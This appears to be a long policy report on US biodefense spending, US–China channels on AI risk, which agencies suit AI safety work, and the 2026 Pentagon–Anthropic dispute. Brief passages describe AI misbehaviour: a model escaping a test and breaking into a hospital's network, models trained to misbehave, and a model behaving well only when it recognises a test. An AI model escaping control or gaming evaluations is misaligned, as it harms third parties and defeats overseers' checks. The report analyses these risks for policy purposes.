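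More laboratories and staff mean more places where an accident can happen and more people who might misuse a pathogen. If one cleared person in a million would carry out an attack in any given year (a made-up rate), the chance of at least one attack in 20 years would be under 2% with 900 cleared people and about 16% with 9,000. Experts told GAO that new laboratories are also riskier than old ones because their staff have less experience. By 2007, Texas A&M University had failed to report that staff had been exposed to select agents, and a new level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had lost power.

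The record since then has been better than critics feared. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since it began in 2003, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness among the public. This is good evidence that serious accidents aren't common, but weaker evidence that they are very rare. Even if the chance of a serious accident were 13% a year, the country would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 22 years without any.

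GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) recommended that the White House name one body to decide how many such laboratories the country needed, assess their combined risk and set national standards. White House staff didn't respond until 2012, when they disagreed with the recommendation. In later testimony, GAO called the oversight of these laboratories duplicative, fragmented and dependent on self-policing. GAO repeated the recommendation in 2023, and its *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the government hadn't acted on it as of December 2025.

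Agencies did act on GAO's narrower recommendations, and had carried out 49 of the 58 it made over a decade on the safety and security of pathogen research. Getting an agency to improve its own procedures is much easier than getting several agencies to accept a new agency with authority over them. By 2009, universities, contractors and local officials also had laboratories to protect, so the best time to create an overseer was probably before the government distributed the money.

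### A suspect inside the biodefense program

The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years investigating the letters. They first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, but later cleared him. In 2007 they traced the anthrax to a flask kept by a scientist there, Bruce Ivins. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

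If that is right, the attack that made the biodefense program grow came from inside the program. By the end of fiscal 2008 the government had budgeted about $41 billion for civilian biodefense, most of it before investigators knew where the anthrax had come from. The Justice Department's account of Ivins's motive is also uncomfortable for anyone seeking security funding. The department alleged that his life's work on anthrax vaccines had seemed destined for failure "absent an unexpected event".

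No jury ever heard the case, and the scientific evidence was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic tests were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but didn't prove it. Some of the mutations that linked the flask to the letters might have arisen separately, and the FBI hadn't looked into this rigorously. The reviewers also couldn't tell how much skill the attacker needed. They took no position on Ivins's guilt and didn't examine the rest of the case against him, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

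The warning about insiders doesn't depend entirely on whether Ivins sent the letters. The reviewers agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. Fort Detrick received the bacteria and shared them with laboratories around the world, and according to the Justice Department, nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. The reviewers wanted a closer look at samples from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group, where tests had found inconsistent traces of the strain. But even a foreign terrorist with the Ames strain would almost certainly have got it, directly or indirectly, from a research laboratory.

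The FBI's checks for access to pathogens would probably not stop someone like Ivins. They are electronic searches of records, which a respected scientist with decades of service and no criminal record would pass. In 2024 they ruled out 18 people, most often for being in the country illegally. GAO recommended in 2009 that the government invest in better ways to keep track of pathogens, since existing inventories couldn't rule out misuse by staff. GAO later noted that the Agriculture Department had not reported any such investment.

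### When defense looks like a weapons program

Some biodefense research, which officials call threat characterization, studies the threat itself. To know whether a vaccine would work against an attack, scientists may want to know what an attacker could make, and sometimes the surest way to find out is to make a small amount of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work with dangerous agents for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Other governments can't observe that purpose, and if the work is secret, they may not hear the official explanation either.

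The United States was doing such research before the anthrax letters. On September 4, 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that a Pentagon team had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could. The government called both projects defensive, and they may well have been, but American officials would surely have been alarmed to find Iran doing the same.

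Such suspicion may have helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons program, the largest in history, which the country ran secretly after joining the convention. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons, and one man's memoir can't show how much this belief mattered. But his account suggests that a visit can sometimes change an expert's mind.

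The convention has no system of inspections. Its members began negotiating one in 1995, as Whitehair and Brugger recount, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them, and allowed investigations if another country accused them of cheating. In late July more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part supported the draft as a basis for agreement.

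The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on July 25, 2001, almost two months before the first anthrax letter. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) said the protocol would not help verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The first objection was reasonable, because a weapons program can fit inside an ordinary-looking building and an inspector might find nothing. Supporters answered that inspections didn't have to catch every cheat and only had to make cheating riskier for a government considering it.

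The letters therefore can't explain why the United States rejected the protocol, though they might have been a reason to reconsider. Instead, on December 7, the last day of a conference to review the convention, American diplomats proposed ending the negotiations altogether. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that the conference was suspended for a year.

The agreement might have failed even without US opposition. Some other governments wanted to weaken the convention and would probably have held out for changes that the United States and its allies couldn't accept. But the United States took the blame, and then greatly expanded its biodefense laboratories, which international inspectors had no right to visit. One new laboratory, a Homeland Security center at Fort Detrick that cost almost $190 million to build, assesses biological threats and does much of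 its work in secret.

It is hard to show that this led any country to start a weapons program, but it did leave the United States with fewer ways to answer accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that Ukrainian laboratories supported by the Pentagon were making biological weapons. It offered no credible evidence, and a government that makes such claims in bad faith will keep making them whatever inspectors find. Inspections would help more with governments that are honestly unsure.

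### Help against COVID-19

The best argument for the spending is that a vaccine works against a virus wherever the virus came from. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson 2017) describes how presidents and legislators of both parties built programs for natural epidemics and accidents as well as attacks. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that Project BioShield had added 11 products to the national emergency stockpile by 2014, but that people still disagreed about whether the program had succeeded.

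COVID-19 was the real test of US biodefense spending. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had given the start-up Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines based on messenger RNA, long before any were sold. In 2020 BARDA paid for much of the development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and several others. Americans got their first doses under an emergency authorization, which the Project BioShield law had created for drugs without full approval. In 2022 the government also fought an mpox outbreak with a vaccine it had bought in case of a smallpox attack.

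How much difference this made is debatable. Pfizer developed its vaccine without US government money, although it had a government order for the finished doses, and the vaccine was authorized a week before Moderna's. Still, nobody knew in early 2020 which vaccine would work, so it was sensible to pay for several.

Less glamorous parts of the program had been shrinking for years. Sell and Watson found that the 2014 budget proposed 46% less for preparing hospitals than in 2006, and 30% less for state and local health departments than in 2002. Officials hadn't fully replaced the masks they took from the stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and better-funded hospitals and health departments might have saved some of them.

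The evidence that the most dangerous research helped is weaker. GAO reviewed studies in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that could make them more harmful to people. It found broad agreement that such work is risky, but no agreement on the extent to which it had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on this research, and the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for it the following month. The stockpiles, vaccine technology and agencies that helped in 2020 were mostly separate from these experiments, so the government could have had most of the benefit with less danger.

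The funding has also remained unsteady. In July 2026 the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR (2026), put the cost of medical defenses for 2025 through 2029 at $66.9 billion and expected funding to fall short by half. The estimate does not weigh that cost against other government spending, and ASPR would manage much of the money. But CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* notes that the estimate came during an Ebola outbreak in Africa, after deep cuts to preparedness.

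### What would carry over to AI safety?

So far the US government has spent far too little on AI safety to repeat these mistakes. Its AI testing center gets $10 million a year, less than 0.2% of what civilian biodefense got in 2013. But biodefense funding was also small until the fall of 2001. If an AI system caused a disaster, Congress might approve billions within months, before anyone had decided who should oversee the work.

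Some of that money would probably go to research with dangerous models, such as versions without safeguards or ones trained to misbehave. If dozens of universities and contractors held such models, each would be a target for thieves and could have an accident. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. A government that planned to fund this work widely should first find out who already has such models, which is much easier while few organizations do.

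AI safety researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing a model over a network while its weights stay with the developer. Biologists don't have this option, because studying a live virus requires having it in a laboratory. The government could therefore pay for a lot of AI safety research without creating many more copies of dangerous models.

Government work on AI would also add to a danger that companies have already created. Nearly all the anthrax research that mattered in 2001 depended on government money or laboratories. AI companies build powerful models to make money, whatever the state spends on safety, so a government team that tests one of these models adds little risk and may find a serious fault. The biodefense comparison is therefore a weaker argument against public testing. It is a better argument against secret contracts to build new attack systems to study, because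 a rival would find the purpose of those systems as hard to judge as that of germ research.

Whether AI safety funding would have side benefits, as biodefense funding did, depends on what it pays for. Secure networks and quick software repairs would have such benefits, much as a vaccine helps against both a natural epidemic and an attack. Studies of misuse would do little against misalignment. But most of the money that Congress called biodefense went to programs with wider uses, and a security budget for AI could likewise fund alignment research if officials defined the threat broadly enough.

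Such research would also need steady funding, because people who know how to test advanced models can quickly find better-paid work at the companies that build them. A stockpile, by contrast, can sit in a warehouse for a few years after Congress loses interest.

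## Can military and security channels bring rival states to cooperate on AI risk?

Rival states have cooperated through military and security channels when both feared the same accident and neither had to reveal much to prevent it. The United States and China made narrow agreements of this kind about AI in 2024 and 2026. They agreed that people would decide on the use of nuclear weapons and on major military operations, and that the two governments would warn each other about AI incidents. Neither country has accepted a limit on the models its companies build.

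### What security officials can offer a rival

Suppose two hostile countries would both be safer if each put better locks on its missiles. Their diplomats can agree on that in principle, but they don't know, as weapons scientists do, how the locks work or which details would help someone defeat them. Military officers have seen accidents firsthand and know how easily a rival could mistake one for an attack. Security agencies own the satellites and sensors that show whether a rival is keeping the agreement.

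The same people have good reasons to refuse. An expert who helps a rival with the locks on its missiles also learns about the missiles, and each side's questions reveal gaps in its own knowledge. Safety help can also make the rival stronger. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a safety technique that also improves the model's performance.

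Military contacts are easy to cancel when a government wants to show displeasure. China cut off several after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Warships and nuclear locks

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some aimed their guns at each other or steered into each other's path. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement largely by themselves, and the US secretary of the navy and the Soviet navy's commander signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

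Under the agreement, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Each navy must warn of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, and they kept doing so after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

American officials reported fewer serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, though better relations in the early 1970s may have helped. The agreement didn't end deliberate confrontations, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. It also left out submerged submarines, whose movements both navies wanted to keep secret, and it didn't limit how many ships either side could build. The agreement was easy to apply because both captains could see what had happened. An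 AI system that causes damage in another country may not leave such clear evidence of who was responsible.

Nuclear locks required the two sides to share more. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and officials had to consider whether the Soviet Union should have them too. A Soviet officer acting without orders could start a nuclear war, so better Soviet locks would protect Americans. But explaining the locks might reveal how American weapons worked. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared the basic designs, which were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information.

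Later locks were more complicated, and engineers built them more deeply into the weapons. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration debated offering such locks to Pakistan, an uneasy partner whose weapons it feared terrorists might steal. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the administration had decided the law didn't allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and other security equipment instead.

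Some AI safeguards are like the early locks, since a developer can explain the idea in a published paper. Others depend on a company's own code and data. If a Chinese lab were offered American monitoring software, it would have much the same worry as the Pakistanis did.

### Why the Chinese laboratory exchanges ended

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on a large scale in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped settle a dispute over how to verify a treaty limiting underground tests. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites.

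The laboratories then worked together on guarding and counting Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which thieves might have sold to terrorists. This work grew even though the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years, in 1994. Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after the two countries fell out over Ukraine.

The American laboratories began a similar exchange with China's nuclear weapons academy in 1994. The scientists discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report in which it accused China of stealing American warhead secrets and treated the scientific contacts as an opening for spies. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month, which Washington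 said was a mistake, also damaged relations. The exchanges stopped that year.

The fear of spying had some basis. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that espionage had probably helped China develop its weapons, and they listed contact with American scientists among China's other sources of information. But the best-known loss, that of details about the W88 warhead, happened before the exchanges began. The government investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but never charged him with spying for China. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information.

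Espionage alone doesn't explain why the program with Russia lasted 15 years longer than the one with China, since Russia had spied on the United States too. The most likely reason is that Americans feared stolen Russian uranium and had no comparable fear about China's. Few members of Congress would have argued that ending the program with China put Americans in danger.

### Talks about AI before 2026

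The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had pushed the chip controls through, led the American delegation with a State Department official. China sent a diplomat responsible for North America. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

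That November in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the White House's account covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A president might then have six minutes to act on a mistaken AI warning, while still technically controlling the decision to launch.

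Unofficial talks went further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, they recommended research on how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. These proposals don't bind any government, though some of the Chinese participants advise their own.

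Several of the same people helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies. Foreigners can talk to it about loss of control, but it has no power over Chinese companies.

The United States and China had little official contact on AI in 2025. In July China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, while the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October and concentrated on trade. Days later Secretary Hegseth announced that he and China's defense minister had agreed to set up military channels for preventing clashes, but he didn't connect them to AI.

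### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that in July several former American officials argued that such talks would serve US security because Washington would learn about Chinese advances, risks and weaknesses. This argument could persuade China hawks, but it would also give Chinese security officials a reason to avoid the talks.

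Economic officials prepared the next step during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Their discussions covered a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

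ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI. Both texts refer to "incidents", but the quoted passages don't define the term.

The definition matters a great deal for loss of control. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. Chinese investigators would find an attack by an American model and might suspect the National Security Agency, especially if they already expected Americans to sabotage Chinese AI projects. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the Americans would have to admit a company had lost control of its model, and the Chinese might want proof, such as records that also reveal weaknesses in the company's security. If the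 channel covers only attacks by criminals and terrorists, Washington might not call at all.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

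Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent said it applied to "major" military actions, which might leave out a single drone strike. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. It is unclear whether the two governments held the separate dialogue session they had promised for November.

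### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the conference left the question undecided, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A group of government experts had finished three years of work on these weapons that September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the group's final report "significantly watered down" but reports that a record number of states favored negotiating a treaty.

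These talks are about human control of weapons, so they don't cover a research model that escapes from a company. China's position comes closest to that problem. In earlier papers for the conference, it proposed banning only weapons that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China would give up very little under such a ban, because hardly any commander would want a weapon like that.

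The military powers hindered the UN talks on "killer robots" more than they helped. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. Armed forces may accept rules to prevent accidents but are much less willing to accept rules against weapons they expect to need.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

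Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of AI safety work for four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

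| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Tests of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

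Protocols rank first in these ratings, followed by verification, tests and infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues themselves say only that the first two areas are less challenging than the other two, and that governments shouldn't rule those out.

Protocols are safe to share because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. The new US–China channel, for example, needs a protocol that defines an AI incident and what a government should report about it. Rivals could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without describing their own defenses.

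Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company used for a training run. Inspectors might also notice a data center's security equipment. Stalin had a similar fear about the Baruch Plan, that foreigners would use it to spy on Soviet factories. The Open Skies Treaty reduced a similar problem for surveillance flights by allowing only approved sensors with a fixed resolution. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in the open and paying people who find backdoors in it.

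Testing is harder to share because testers try to bring out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers, and developers then built that instruction into products. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also contain secret knowledge, which tests for false or biased answers usually don't. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could therefore be fairly safe or quite risky, depending on which tests he meant.

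Infrastructure includes shared computers, which a rival could use for weapons research. It also includes systems that monitor and restrain AI models. Having rivals evaluate these systems together is one of the more promising ideas for cooperating on loss of control, and Bucknall and colleagues think it would carry less risk than testing the models themselves.

The ratings are the judgment of 22 researchers, not measured results. Some of the researchers work at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the scientists' dialogues and so has an interest in cooperation. They rated the dangers of sharing but not its benefits. A protocol that contains nothing new is safe to share partly because nobody learns anything from it, and the most useful safety method might be one that an American company would never give to a Chinese lab.

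### Does the security framing open these channels or close them?

People who think treating AI as a security threat closes channels for cooperation can point to 1999, when fear of Chinese spies ended a program meant to make nuclear material safer, and to the current American position. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said a lead for American labs was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a split on the day of the summit. An American official who sees Chinese AI mainly as a threat will find it hard to approve help that might make a Chinese model work better.

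But the two governments have kept talking while the restrictions tightened. China agreed to the Geneva talks a year and a half after the first chip controls, and to the human-control statement in Shenzhen three days after the latest controls. The focus on security also made agreement acceptable to a president who opposes international regulation, since keeping humans in charge of weapons doesn't slow American companies down.

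| Talks | Who led them | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Not named in public accounts |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The two presidents | Human control of nuclear weapons only |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists | Central |
| Washington, September 2026 | Presidents, after talks between economic officials | Depends on the definition of an incident |
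| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The same | Human control of military decisions |
| UN conference, November 2026 | Disarmament diplomats | Human control of weapons |

Loss of control received the most attention in discussions that governments did not attend. The latest official talks, in 2026, went through the Treasury rather than security agencies, so they are weak evidence that military channels work better than civilian ones. They show that leaders will discuss a security danger through whichever officials are already talking to each other.

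The security framing seems to help states reach agreements that prevent accidents between their armed forces, but to hinder any that would reveal or limit what their best models can do. Agreeing to alert each other about an escaped model would therefore be easier than agreeing to limit training, which would require inspectors and make each country give up some of the advantage it is seeking.

An alert between governments helps only if someone answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The American and Soviet navies had such a habit after 1972, because their officers met every year whether or not anything had gone wrong. A US-China channel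 on AI could easily copy this with named officials on both sides, regular practice calls, and at least one exercise in which an AI model attacks without being told to.

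## Which security institutions make good partners, and on what terms?

No American security agency suits every kind of AI safety work. CAISI is the natural place to test models, the nuclear weapons laboratories can check answers that few other people are allowed to read, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, can fund research that scientists are free to publish. The Pentagon as a whole has more power over AI companies than any of these. In 2026 it used that power against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

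### What to look for

A safety advocate could ask six questions about a possible partner:

- Does its mandate cover accidents, such as a model misbehaving on its own, as well as enemies?
- Does it have technical staff? Without them, officials have to take a company's word for what a model can do.
- Does it have legal authority over something companies need, such as exports, contracts or secret information?
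- How far is it from offensive missions, which give an agency a reason to keep software flaws secret?
- Can it publish what it finds, so that outsiders can correct its mistakes?
- Would its work last if a new president took office or the current one lost interest?

These qualities rarely go together, since the agencies that hold the most classified information usually publish the least. The ratings below are rough judgments of where each body stood in late 2026, and reasonable people could rate many of them a step higher or lower.

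| Body | Covers accidents | Technical staff | Legal authority | Distance from offense | Freedom to publish | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Export-control bureau (BIS) | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Energy Department and nuclear labs | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| NSA's AI security work | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
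| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Pentagon | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| DARPA | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| State Department | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Congressional committees | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

CAISI's work comes closest to what safety advocates want, but its position is the most fragile. Its tests are voluntary, and in November it still had no permanent director and no clear right to publish its findings.

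The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a shipment of chips almost immediately, so it is the right partner for tracking where chips go. It has little expertise in judging AI models. The bureau will probably outlast any president, but the chip rules have changed several times under the current one.

Besides designing weapons, the nuclear laboratories have worked for decades to prevent accidental detonations, so their scientists are used to working on dangers that involve no enemy. But their legal authority over nuclear secrets doesn't extend to AI models in general.

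The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, publishes advice on protecting AI systems from attackers. It is a good source of warnings about spies, but a company should be more careful about reporting newly discovered software flaws to the NSA, because the agency also attacks foreign networks.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence mainly coordinates other agencies, and in 2025 it announced a plan to cut its staff by almost half. Its influence on AI comes from Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, so it could disappear if he left.

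DARPA has funded research since 1958 under presidents of both parties. In 2017 it started a program to make machine learning systems easier for people to understand, which would help against misalignment as well as ordinary errors. The finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, released their tools for finding and fixing software flaws as open source. DARPA also funds weapons research, and it has no power to compel AI companies to act.

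The State Department can negotiate with rivals, but in July 2025 it laid off more than 1,300 people and merged the bureau that had commissioned Gladstone's report into a larger one. Congressional committees can't test a model, and their bills often fail. But they can give every other body in the table a better mandate, and a law is harder to reverse than a secretary's memo. In October 2026 senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

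Different jobs need different qualities in a partner, so adding up each row and choosing the highest score would be a mistake. Suppose a university group thinks it can detect when a model is behaving well only because it recognizes a test. It could ask DARPA for money and publish the method, then ask CAISI to try it on unreleased models. If the method worked, a congressional committee could require the Pentagon to use it before buying a model. The NSA would add little unless the group feared that spies would steal its work.

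### What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about?

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company had done much to accommodate them. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

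In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a broader contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic set the limit on weapons because Claude wasn't reliable enough. On surveillance, it argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI can do. For example, officials may be able to buy many kinds of personal data legally, but until recently they had too few analysts to combine it into a file on every citizen. If AI removes that obstacle, a promise to follow the law protects people less than it used to.

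The Pentagon's main argument was that the elected president, who commands the armed forces, should make military decisions rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. Secretary Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a poor procedure in the middle of an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, similarly argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful uses.

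Anthropic answered that it wasn't asking for a veto, because the Pentagon could buy another company's model. CEO Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's answer is a good one as long as other models are about as good. If one company's model were much better than the rest, its refusal would come close to a veto, and the Pentagon's argument would be stronger.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

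Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

### Why did two courts reach different answers?

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which courts review in different places. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

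| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a law on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers, as the court read it | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product and deny its use |
| Early ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the ban and the designation | April 8: the court declined to suspend the designation |
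| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Latest position | The government's appeal of the March ruling was still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. She noted that Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and that the Pentagon wrote down its reasons only after he had announced the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic.

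The D.C. appeals court saw the same dispute as a contract disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but the judges held that motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could train a future one to refuse military tasks, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

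The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin struck down a government-wide ban and an order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, neither of which the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. court considered a narrower measure, which removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them. A government could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier it disagrees with, but that would not give it the right to ruin the supplier's other business.

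Even so, the D.C. ruling should worry safety advocates more than the loss of one contract. Developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse some requests. If a court can treat that training as manipulation whatever the developer's motive, an official could label a safeguard they dislike a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately deceptive acts and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticizes the uncertainty for contractors.

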